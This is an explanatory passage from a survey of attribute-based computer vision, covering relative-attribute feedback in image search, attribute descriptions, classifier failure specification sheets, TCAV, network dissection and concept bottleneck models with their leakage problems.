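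Relevance feedback needs good examples of both relevant and irrelevant images, and it did better on faces when it had a mixture of the two. Marking another photograph of the right person as relevant is very effective because the face collection contains only eight people. In one search with attribute feedback, the results matched everything the user had said about a face but showed the wrong person.

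These simulated users had an advantage over real ones. They based their comparisons on the system's own attribute scores, with some random noise, so their use of "formal" or "feminine" largely matched the system's. Kovashka and colleagues therefore also collected feedback from Mechanical Turk workers for 16 targets in each dataset. After eight statements, attribute feedback was better on shoes and faces and about equal on scenes, where workers seemed less sure what attributes such as "perspective" meant. The workers saw examples from both ends of each attribute's ranking, which showed them how the system used the word. The researchers also combined answers from up to five workers and used the most confident ones, so a single user's feedback would probably be noisier.

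Attribute feedback kept its advantage in shoe searches that began with three descriptive keywords. Kovashka and colleagues also built a version that accepts both kinds of feedback, because users may sometimes find it easier to mark a picture as right or wrong than to say how it differs from what they want.

### Letting the system choose the comparison

Users tend to comment on obvious differences, which may not narrow the search much. For example, telling the system that the desired shoe is lower on the leg than a boot rules out very little, because most shoes are. In *Attribute Pivots for Guiding Relevance Feedback in Image Search* (2013), Kovashka and Grauman had the system ask users questions instead, as in twenty questions.

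For each attribute, the system sorts the images by score and takes the middle one as the *pivot*. For example, the user might be shown the pivot for "shiny" and say whether their target is more, less or equally shiny. If the answer is "more", the next pivot for "shiny" is the middle image of the shinier half. If it is "equally", there are no more questions about shininess. To choose the next question, the system estimates how much each attribute's question would reduce its uncertainty about which images are relevant. Because it considers only one pivot per attribute, choosing a question from the full shoe collection took 0.05 seconds, whereas considering every image would have taken about 11 minutes.

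If all the attribute scores were right, the system could discard half of the images after each answer. But even on test pairs that people had compared, the ranking functions put 23 per cent of shoes, 30 per cent of faces and 33 per cent of scenes in the wrong order. A version that discarded images lost the target in about 93 per cent of searches. Kovashka and Grauman instead estimate the probability that image i has more of an attribute than pivot p as

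1/(1 + exp(α(aᵢ − aₚ) + β)),

where aᵢ and aₚ are the two scores and α and β are constants fitted to people's comparisons. The system multiplies the probabilities for all the user's answers to estimate how relevant an image is. A misjudged attribute lowers the target's position in the list but doesn't remove it.

With simulated users, the target reached the top 40 results after an average of 12 questions for shoes, 10 for scenes and 4 for faces. Asking about a random attribute of the current top result took 21, 21 and 9 questions. The 12 questions for shoes are not far from the ideal, since perfect halving would take nine to cut 14,658 shoes to fewer than 40. Mechanical Turk workers also tried the system live on 1,000 shoes. On average, they gave 1.9 answers before the top ten included a shoe that other workers had judged very similar to the target, compared with 3.15 when the questions were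 about the top result. The gains on faces were small because face attributes were hard for both people and the system to compare.

Kovashka and colleagues also compared this version with the one in which users choose what to say. Workers used both versions to search for 20 shoes, giving five pieces of feedback per search. Answering the system's questions was quicker, but the target ended up slightly lower in the results, and workers were much less certain of their answers. A pivot that best divides the collection may be hard to compare with the target. In the one search where all five workers agreed on every answer, the system's questions worked better than the users' own comments.

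### What people imply

Parikh and Grauman's *Implied Feedback* (2013) turned Parikh's idea of "reading between the lines" into a method. In one example, a witness looking at photographs of suspects says the culprit was less chubby than man B. Man A, another of the suspects shown, is also less chubby than B. The culprit is probably not less chubby than A, or the witness would have used A for the comparison. So although the witness gave only an upper limit, the choice of B suggests that the culprit's chubbiness is between A's and B's.

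Parikh and Grauman trained a ranking function instead of programming this rule directly. They described each piece of feedback with 31 numbers, such as how close the target is to the chosen picture and how close it is to the ones the user passed over, and trained the function to score the true target above other images. If users don't behave as the example assumes, training can give the corresponding numbers little weight.

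The training data came from a game on Mechanical Turk. Players saw a secret image and eight others, and gave a clue to help an imagined partner guess the secret one. About 60 people supplied around 1,200 clues for each of three collections. The trained function ranked the target up to 10 percentile points higher, or about 100 places among 1,000 shoes, than a method that favours images with more of the requested attribute. In one search, the user asked for something shinier than a chosen shoe but had passed over even shinier ones. The simpler method favoured the shiniest shoes and ranked the target 953rd, while the trained function ranked it 93rd.

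A function trained on one collection also improved searches in the others, so it had learned something about how people give clues, not just about shoes. Training on a single user's clues usually improved results further, but it made them worse for attribute feedback on faces.

People also convey information by which attributes they mention first. Wolves and bears are both furry, but someone describing a wolf might start with "fierce". Turakhia and Parikh, in *Attribute Dominance* (2013), call an attribute *dominant* if people tend to choose it over others when describing an image or a category. They showed workers pictures of a category along with two attributes at a time, and asked which attribute they would use to describe the category. The absence of an attribute could also be dominant, as with animals that don't walk on four legs.

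Turakhia and Parikh split the workers in half and compared the two groups' orders of attributes. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.94 for animals and 0.93 for faces. Averages over several people agree more closely than individuals do, so a single user's order would be less predictable. A model that predicted the order from an image reached correlations of 0.66 for animals and 0.61 for faces, while using the same order for every category gave 0.54 and 0.50.

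The predicted order can improve both search and zero-shot learning. If a person's description of an animal begins with "striped", the system favours images in which stripes are present and likely to be mentioned first. With 27 attributes instead of the original 85, this method reached 83.7 per cent of Lampert and colleagues' accuracy on unseen animals, or about 34 per cent of images recognised. When the order came from other workers' answers instead of the model, accuracy reached 68 per cent. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because those workers had answered about the image's true category, and their order was a strong clue to what the animal was.

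## Describing images, predictions and failures in attribute words

A machine can use attribute words to describe what a picture shows, to explain why a model gave an answer, or to warn that a model is likely to be wrong. Each use needs its own evidence. A description is correct if the words fit the picture. An explanation is faithful only if the model's answer depended on the property named in the explanation. A warning is useful if the model fails more often when the named attributes are present, even if those attributes don't cause the failures.

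An attribute can correctly describe an image without explaining the model's prediction, as in the earlier example of the white polar bear. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained four neural networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. One network's captions always named the object, while the others had some captions replaced with random words. They then removed the captions to see what each network had used. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but some depended on the caption to recognise cucumbers. Suppose one of those networks labels a captioned photograph "cucumber", and a separate attribute detector adds "because it is long and green". Those words fit the picture, but the network based its answer on the caption and might change it if the caption were removed.

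### Describing an image by comparison

Parikh and Grauman used their ranking functions to describe a new image by comparing it with others. For each attribute, the system picks one reference image that shows the attribute more strongly and one that shows it less strongly. It chooses them so that an eighth of the training images lie between the new image and each reference. In a collection of 240 images, it would compare an image ranked 100th for "open" with the images ranked 69th and 131st, which leaves 30 images in each gap. If one side has too few images, the system uses the most extreme image on that side.

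Closer references would make the description too precise to be useful, and more distant ones would make it trivial. Parikh and Grauman offered the rule as a simple first version and suggested that research on which differences people notice could improve it.

The system can also compare an image with whole categories. It describes a scene as "less open than coasts" if at least half of the coast images score higher. It described two scenes with the same yes-or-no description differently, one as less natural than forests and the other as less natural than highways.

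Parikh and Grauman tested the descriptions on 18 people, only some of whom knew computer vision. In each of 30 cases, 20 with faces and 10 with scenes, people read a description based on three randomly chosen attributes and ranked three candidate images by how well they fitted it. One group received relative descriptions and the other received yes-or-no descriptions, along with example pictures that showed what each attribute meant.

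People's first guess was right 48 per cent of the time with relative descriptions and 34 per cent with yes-or-no ones. Random guessing would give 33 per cent, so the yes-or-no descriptions barely helped. Even with relative descriptions, people chose the wrong image more than half the time. The study was small, and each person saw only one kind of description, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

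### Specification sheets

In *Towards Transparent Systems*, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014) proposed that a vision system should come with a *specification sheet*, a list of the situations in which it tends to fail. The sheet for a face recognition system might list photos taken in harsh lighting and photos of young white women with heavy make-up. A user could then take a better picture or ignore the system's answer, and a researcher could collect more training images of the people the system confuses.

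The method starts with a trained classifier and a set of images that people have labelled with attributes. It codes each attribute as 1 if present and −1 if absent.

1. It runs the classifier and separates the misclassified images from the correctly classified ones.
2. It divides the misclassified images into K clusters with similar attributes, using a standard method called k-means.
3. For each cluster, it trains a *logistic regression*, which gives the probability that an image x belongs to the cluster rather than to the correctly classified images. This probability is 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)).
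4. It moves each misclassified image to the cluster whose function gives it the highest score, then retrains the functions. It repeats this until the clusters stop changing, which took 3.6 rounds on average.

The training in step 3 chooses the weights w that maximise

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − αΣ|wₘ|,

where yᵢ records whether image i is in the cluster or correctly classified, and wₘ is the weight of attribute m. The second term penalises weights that aren't zero, so most attributes drop out. A larger α leaves a shorter list. The remaining weights translate directly into words, with a positive weight meaning that the attribute is present and a negative one that it is absent. One cluster of misclassified animals became "is slow, and does not have paws".

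An attribute can help separate a cluster from the correct images even if only some of the cluster's images have it. To discourage such attributes, the method replaces each selected attribute's value of 1 or −1 with the fraction of the cluster's images that match the description. Attributes that most of the cluster's images have therefore count more in the next round. A second version splits the clusters repeatedly to form a tree, which is easier for a user to follow than a list.

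Bansal and colleagues tested the sheets on classifiers for 60 public figures, which were right about 55 per cent of the time, and for 37 kinds of animal, which were right about 40 per cent of the time. They used two measures, each summarising results over a range of settings. The first combines *precision*, the share of predicted failures that are real, with *recall*, the share of real failures that the method predicts.

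The second measure compares the system's accuracy with how often the sheet lets people use the system. In *Supplementary Material for Towards Transparent Systems*, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh illustrate this with a classifier that is right 70 per cent of the time. A perfect sheet would flag the 30 per cent of images that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier would be right on all the rest. If the sheet flagged half of the mistakes and nothing else, people could use the classifier on 85 per cent of images, and it would be right on about 82 per cent of those (70/85).

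The table gives the area under the curve for each measure, with the figure for faces first and animals second. Higher is better.

| Method | Precision and recall | Accuracy and frequency of use |
|---|---|---|
| Random warnings | 0.45 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.39 |
| One sheet, with every attribute judged correctly | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.48 |
| The classifier's own uncertainty | 0.64 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.56 |
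| Boosted decision trees trained to predict failure | 0.64 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.56 |
| 21 sheets combined with the classifier's uncertainty | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.58 |

Perfect warnings would score 0.88 and 0.76 on the second measure. The combined method matched or beat the baselines, but a person can't use it as a sheet because it feeds the outputs of 21 sheets into another classifier. A single readable sheet predicted failures better than chance but less well than the classifier's own uncertainty. Bansal and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because an uncertainty score doesn't show what kind of image the classifier fails on.

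Another experiment tested whether people without expertise could apply the descriptions. Mechanical Turk workers received lists of attributes for 24 kinds of failure in each dataset, with no training in what the attributes meant, and judged whether images fitted them. The majority of ten workers was right 85.37 per cent of the time for faces and 73.96 per cent for animals, where guessing would give 50 per cent. This shows that people can match images to the descriptions, but the workers did not use a sheet of these descriptions to decide when to trust a classifier. That would take more effort, since a typical list for faces had 11 clusters with about seven attributes each. The tree version needed only about four checks per cluster.

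A specification sheet lists attributes that accompany mistakes but may not cause them. If a classifier often fails on old Asian actresses, the training set may contain too few of them, or their photographs may be darker. The warning is useful in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a sheet may not identify causes, and that it can't cover kinds of failure missing from the images used to make it.

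### Newer ways to describe errors

Researchers now call a group of related mistakes an *error slice*. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), early methods for finding slices grouped mistakes by their feature vectors and then described each group in words, but the groups often made little sense to people. More recent methods first tag the images with attributes, often using a multimodal language model, and then search for combinations of tags with many errors. The result is closer to a specification sheet, but the available images still limit which failures these methods can find. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the search to systems that locate objects in an image. It proposes causes of failure and checks them against particular regions with a vision-language model.

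A description written by a separate model may reflect that model's associations instead of the classifier's reasons. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a classifier that labels faces as male or female. For one group of misclassified women, one earlier method produced the keyword "native" and another produced "man".

Their own method works on models built to predict through *concepts*, the usual word in this literature for attributes, objects and parts that people can name. It first finds the concepts whose values most affect the model's answer. It then clusters the model's mistakes by its scores for those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

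Konforti and colleagues tested this on datasets with known problem groups, such as land birds photographed over water. For each group, they took the ten most typical images from the best-matching slice and measured what share belonged to the group. On models whose two stages they trained together, the share was 83 per cent for birds and 84 per cent for faces, compared with 62 and 64 per cent for the best earlier method.

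The slices also revealed more specific causes. The model labelled about 80 per cent of land birds over water correctly, so the background alone did not explain the errors. In one slice, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94 per cent of birds with that attribute were water birds. Another slice contained men with blonde hair and no big nose. The model predicted every main concept correctly, but only about 1.5 per cent of the men had this combination, compared with about 22 per cent of the women. The first problem calls for a better size detector and the second for more pictures of such men. However, the method can't diagnose an ordinary network, and it needs concept labels that cover the cause of the failure.

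### Naming a network's units

Several methods look for named concepts inside an ordinary network that is already trained. Such a network processes a picture in layers, each with many *units*. In the convolutional networks common in the 2010s, each unit produces a map of how strongly it responds to different parts of the picture.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared these maps with a collection of images in which people had marked more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they kept only the locations where its response was in the top 0.5 per cent. They then measured how well these locations matched each concept:

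IoU = (area in both the unit's region and the concept's region) / (area in either region).

Suppose that, over the whole collection, a unit responds strongly in 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 300 pixels are in both regions. The total area is 2,200 pixels, so the score is 300/2,200, or 0.14. The method labels a unit with its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of the same size would pass it if they shared about 8 per cent of their pixels. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold altered the number of labelled units but not which networks had more of them.

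People often disagreed with the automatic labels. Bau and colleagues studied a network trained to recognise scenes, considering only the units that people could interpret. Raters accepted the automatic label for 37 per cent of these units in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth. They accepted labels written by people for 82 and 91 per cent of the units in those layers. Part of the difference comes from the list of concepts, since a unit that responds to something missing from the list can't receive the right name. A person had labelled one unit "horizontal lines", but the automatic label was "crosswalk".

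Bau and colleagues also tested whether the match between units and concepts was an accident. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of the same units, in a way that later layers could undo. The network could therefore give exactly the same answers, but the mixtures matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original units. Training had evidently aligned some units with nameable concepts, although the network did not need this alignment to be accurate.

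A unit's label doesn't show that the network uses the unit for a particular answer. A unit may respond to lamps without affecting the score for "bedroom". The labels themselves are also difficult to check. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many common measures of label quality failed simple tests, because their scores did not change after massive changes to the concept labels.

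### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

*Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV), by Kim and colleagues, measures whether a concept affects a network's score for a category. Users define the concept with pictures, so they can test concepts the network never learned as labels. To test whether "striped" matters for "zebra", they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and record the numbers one layer of the network produces for each picture. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The *concept activation vector* v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

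Let f(x) be the layer's output for image x, and let h turn that output into the score for "zebra". The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))]/ε = ∇h(f(x))·v.

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score changes with each of the layer's numbers. If S(x) is positive, a small step in the "striped" direction raises the score. With only two numbers, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so the concept counts in favour of "zebra" for this image. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this is true:

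TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images).

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose average score differed significantly from 0.5. In widely used networks, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras, but "female" also mattered for aprons. In the caption experiment, the scores closely followed what the networks had used. When people used heat maps of important pixels to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52 per cent of the time, close to chance.

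Kim and colleagues also tested a network that graded diabetic eye disease. For the mild stage, the TCAV score was fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that indicates a more advanced stage, and the network often graded mild cases as more severe than they were. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the network to give this sign less weight. TCAV can reveal such a problem, but it gives the doctor no way to correct it.

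The TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the zebra score, not by how much, so a concept that raises it slightly for every image gets a 1, the same as one that raises it greatly. Counting only signs also makes the TCAV score unstable for concepts with almost no influence. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that S(x) stays near zero for these concepts, so random variation can flip its sign. Using more pictures makes the concept direction more stable but may not stabilise the TCAV score.

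*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the usual remedy, averaging scores from several sets of random pictures. Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting a fixed number of pictures across several runs makes each direction less accurate. They use all the pictures for one direction and replace each yes-or-no count with Φ(αS(x)), where S(x) is the sensitivity and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about one half, and α sets how quickly the value approaches 0 or 1.

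The direction itself may be wrong. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that directions from support vector machines, a common choice, could give arbitrary TCAV scores. In a test on artificial birds whose true features were known, noise gave one network's "wing" score the wrong sign. Directions based on the average difference between pictures of the concept and other pictures worked better. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a direction may mix several concepts, depend on where the concept appears in the picture, or have different effects in different layers. S(x) describes the effect of only a very small step, so it may not predict the effect of a larger change. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) therefore changes the layer's output by a larger amount and measures the result.

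### Splitting a score into concepts

TCAV tests one concept at a time. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, tried to divide a category's whole score among named concepts. Their method uses the network's last step, which in many networks computes the score for category k as wₖ·a + bₖ, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs a plus a constant bₖ.

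They first trained a linear detector for each of 660 objects and parts, which gives every concept c a direction q_c. They then wrote the category's weights as a sum of concept directions:

wₖ = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r.

The method adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the *residual* r, the part that the concepts leave unexplained. It allows only positive values of s, because "sofa" is easier to understand as a reason than "not a sofa". Multiplying both sides by a splits the score for a particular image in the same way:

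wₖ·a + bₖ = s₁(q₁·a) + … + sₙ(qₙ·a) + r·a + bₖ.

For a picture that the network labelled "topiary garden", the concept "hedge" contributed 21.0 per cent of the score, "palm" 7.6 per cent and "tail" 6.6 per cent. Four more concepts contributed between 3 and 6 per cent each, and the residual was 46.0 per cent.

The method can show that a correct answer rests on doubtful evidence. One network correctly recognised a crosswalk, but "airplane" was among the main contributions to that prediction. It also recognised a market partly through "sofa". Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons.

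The terms always add up to the network's actual score, a property that neither Network Dissection nor TCAV has. The terms' names are less certain, because an "airplane" detector may respond to something else, just as a "wheel" detector can respond to metal. Each concept's share also depends on the vocabulary, because many concept directions overlap and adding one concept can reduce the shares of others. In one network that classified scenes, the residual, which is the part of the score the named concepts don't explain, averaged 65.9 per cent. Zhou and colleagues add that even an enormous vocabulary might not remove it, since a network may use visual features that match no human concept.

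They asked Mechanical Turk workers to compare explanations of the same answer. On average, workers found these more reasonable than heat maps or explanations based on Network Dissection's labels. But the workers could not inspect the network's calculations, so their preference is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to them.

### Testing explanations by changing the picture

A more direct way to test whether a model depends on an attribute is to change the attribute and measure the model's response. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) automates such experiments. Its agent uses a language model to propose an attribute, generates or edits pictures to test it, and records the vision model's scores. To check its explanation, the agent then generates new pictures with and without the attribute. If the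 scores don't differ enough, it revises the explanation and tries again, usually settling on an explanation after two to four rounds.

The agent found that a CLIP model recognised teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The reliance on crosswalks matters for driving because people also cross elsewhere.

Li and colleagues also built 130 models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. The agent's explanations predicted the models' behaviour better than those of earlier methods, including an agent that didn't check its conclusions. In ten further models, the score depended on two attributes. When both were required, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, the agent found both in 80 per cent of cases. When either was enough, it found both in only 20 per cent,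 probably because it stopped after finding the first.

These experiments are better evidence of dependence than a matching label, but a generated classroom differs from a generated street in more than one attribute, so the agent may still name the wrong one. The agent was also less accurate on models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly when a man wore the apron. Li and colleagues think the language model's biases may have limited which explanations the agent tried.

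## Models that must predict through named attributes

It is hard to find out which attributes a trained network relied on. A *concept bottleneck model* settles part of the question by design. It first predicts values for a list of named concepts, then predicts the category from those values alone.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave a name to an existing idea. Kumar and colleagues' face classifiers and Lampert and colleagues' zero-shot method had already worked in two such stages, but neural networks trained directly on category labels overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a bottleneck model by giving one layer exactly one unit per concept and adding a training loss that pushes each unit towards its concept's label. The training images need concept labels as well as category labels, but new images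 need neither.

### Two functions, three ways to train them

The model computes f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into concept values and f turns those values into a prediction. The loss L_C measures errors in the concepts against the image's true concept values c, and L_Y measures errors in the category against its true category y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model; all sums are over the training images.

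| Training | What g minimises | What f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | ΣL_C(g(x), c) | ΣL_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | ΣL_C(g(x), c) | ΣL_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | Σ[L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c)] | the same sum, at the same time as g |

In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and receives g's imperfect predictions only when the model is in use. Sequential training lets f adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training also adjusts g to reduce errors in predicting the category, so a concept's value can drift from its label if that improves the category prediction. The constant λ sets the penalty for this drift. With λ near zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and with a very large λ, it approaches sequential training.

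Koh and colleagues tested the models on CUB's 200 bird species, using 112 of the dataset's 312 attributes, and on 36,369 knee X-rays. For the X-rays, the models graded arthritis severity from 0 to 3 through ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The last column of the table gives the root mean square error in that grade, where lower is better.

| Model | Bird species correct | Bird concepts wrong | Error in arthritis grade |
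|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The ordinary network's concept figure comes from linear detectors trained on its features afterwards. Only about one bird concept in ten is present in a typical case, so a model that always answered "absent" would be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The F1 score shows the difference better because it ignores correct answers of "absent". It is 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the detectors.

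These results, now several years old, showed that a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy much and could even improve it when backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, such as forest paths, and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 37.3 per cent, while the bottleneck models reached 50 to 52 per cent. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so in training it appeared against many types of background.

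### One model for both directions

The list of attribute values both explains the model's prediction and lets a person correct it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which tested such models with people, gives the example of a model that distinguishes Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. The model fails to detect a bird's striped chest and therefore names the wrong species.

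Suppose f is a logistic regression with invented weights of +2 for "striped chest", −1.5 for "warm-coloured chest" and −1 for "plain sides", plus a constant of −1. The score s is the constant plus the weights of the concepts present, and the probability of a Savannah sparrow is 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

| Concepts marked present | Score | Probability of Savannah sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0.27 |
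| Striped chest | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |
| Striped chest, warm-coloured chest | 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.38 |

When g detects nothing, the model answers "Le Conte's". A person who can see the stripes sets "striped chest" to present, and the model recomputes its answer as "Savannah". Changing a value by hand like this is called an *intervention*. The last row shows that if g had also wrongly detected a warm-coloured chest, the person would have to correct both values.

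The person needs to recognise a striped chest but doesn't have to know either sparrow. An intervention is therefore similar to Parkash and Parikh's attribute feedback, except that it changes the answer for one image instead of the training labels. As a result, g will make the same mistake on the next similar photograph. An intervention also changes only a value inside the model. If swelling usually accompanies arthritis, correcting the value for "swelling" can improve the diagnosis even though swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

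### Corrections without people

Koh and colleagues measured how much interventions could raise accuracy. A program, rather than a person, replaced the model's concept values with the dataset's labels.

On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten signs reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The program always corrected the signs in the same order, starting with those that had helped most on separate images. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, although it was slightly worse than the other two bottleneck models before any correction. Its f had learned from true labels, which are what an intervention supplies, while the other two models had learned from g's outputs, which are distributed differently from the true labels.

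A model can also learn concept values that no longer match their names. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, so that training weighted the grade far more than the signs, replacing the predicted signs with the true ones slightly increased the error.

For the birds, each correction covered a whole group of related concepts, such as every possible wing colour, and the program chose the groups at random. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected. The independent model again gained the most, partly because f received unbounded scores instead of probabilities in the sequential and joint models. These scores had no natural value for "present", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores. A joint model that passed probabilities to f responded better to corrections, but its accuracy without them was 77.6 per cent, compared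 with 80.1 per cent for the joint model that passed scores.

Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the results depend on the assumptions that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. The X-ray labels are closer to a real user's answers, since most of them record one radiologist's reading of a particular X-ray.

### Stripes on a hidden chest

Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species in CUB the same attribute labels, which assumes that they look alike. They chose the labels by majority vote within each species because workers disagreed about similar options, such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. They then dropped attributes that applied to fewer than ten species, which left 112.

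A Savannah sparrow photographed from behind can therefore be labelled "striped chest" even though its chest is hidden. CUB records which parts are visible, but Koh and colleagues used this information only in the intervention tests, not in training. To predict the label correctly for that photograph, g has to rely on other cues, such as the bird's back or head. It can learn to recognise the species first and then predict the attributes that go with it. The explanation "Savannah sparrow because of the striped chest" would then be backwards, since the model inferred the striped chest from the species.

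The vote also makes a complete and correct concept list nearly enough to identify the species, because every bird of a species gets the same labels. Using the workers' separate labels for each image, Saralajew and colleagues could identify only 37.5 per cent of the birds. Interventions that copy values from the voted list therefore supply more information than a person could get from looking at the photograph. The X-ray data don't have this problem, because two knees with the same grade can have different signs.

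### How scores carry more than their names

A bottleneck is supposed to pass on only what its concepts' names express. *Leakage* is any other information about the category that gets through in the concept scores. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez give the example of telling cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values can't separate them. But g might score fur slightly higher than tail for cats, and the reverse for dogs.

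Suppose every cat scores 0.98 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and every dog scores 0.95 for fur and 0.98 for tail. Let f compute s = 100 × (fur − tail) and convert it into a probability of "cat" as before. For a cat, s is 3 and the probability is 0.95. For a dog, s is −3 and the probability is 0.05. The explanation in both cases is "it has fur and a tail", which is true but doesn't explain why the answers differ. If a person then confirms that the dog has fur, the fur score is set to 1, s becomes 2, and the probability of "cat" rises to 0.88, so the model gives the wrong answer because it received correct information.

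The usual formal definition of leakage uses *mutual information*, I(A; B), which is the average amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept score Ĉ leaks information about the category Y if I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true concept value. In the example, the score for "fur" fully determines whether the animal is a cat, even though the true value gives no information about this. A score can leak information about another concept in the same way.

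In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested for leakage by narrowing the bottleneck to a single concept. They trained ten models on the knee X-rays, each using a different one of the ten signs as its only concept. If the bottleneck worked, no model should have predicted the grade much better than is possible from the true value of its sign alone.

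| Bottleneck | Error with one sign (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True values of the signs | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The jointly trained models predicted the grade almost as well with one clinical sign as with ten. The single number labeled with that sign's name evidently encoded most of the network's information about the grade.

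Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to find which pixels affected each bird concept. For "wing pattern" the maps covered the entire bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg. This happened with independent training too, so leakage from the category loss can't be the whole explanation. Species-level labels would encourage this behaviour, since a bird's whole appearance predicts its species' leg colour. But Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that heat maps may be a poor tool for studying bottlenecks, so this evidence is weaker than the test with single signs.

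Leakage can remain even when g never trains on the category, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained g to detect two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a collection that contained no 4s or 5s. They then fixed g and trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. f was right 69 per cent of the time. The true concept values would have allowed only a 50 per cent guess, because both concepts were absent from every image. A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it also carries information about the image's other features.

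An incomplete list of concepts makes the problem worse. In another of their tests, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated properties were present, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two disagree half of the time, and then the answer depends on the third. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case scores above a random "no" case, counting ties as half.) The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its scores for the two concepts must also have contained information about the third property.

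### Closing the leak

Independent training largely prevents f from using the extra information carried by small differences in predicted concept values, because f learns only from the true values. However, this training lowers accuracy, especially if important concepts are missing. Havasi and colleagues tried to keep the accuracy by other means, starting with *hard* concepts, where f receives only "present" or "absent" instead of a probability.

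Hard concepts also lose information about how concepts relate to each other, which probabilities can convey. The usual g predicts each concept separately, so it can't express that an animal with fur won't also have scales. Havasi and colleagues instead use an *autoregressive* predictor, which predicts the concepts one after another and uses the earlier answers for each new one. The table gives their results for CUB, where a concept prediction counts as correct only if all 112 values are right.

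| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, probabilities | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard concepts, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never got the whole list of concepts right, but it named the species correctly more often than any other model in the table. The autoregressive model nearly matched its species accuracy and was by far the best at predicting concepts. It also responded best to interventions, while the sequential and joint models got worse as a program corrected more of their concept values. Some of the autoregressive model's success with concepts may come from the species-level labels, because once the first few answers point to a species, the rest of the list follows. That would also explain why its percentages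 for whole lists and species are nearly the same.

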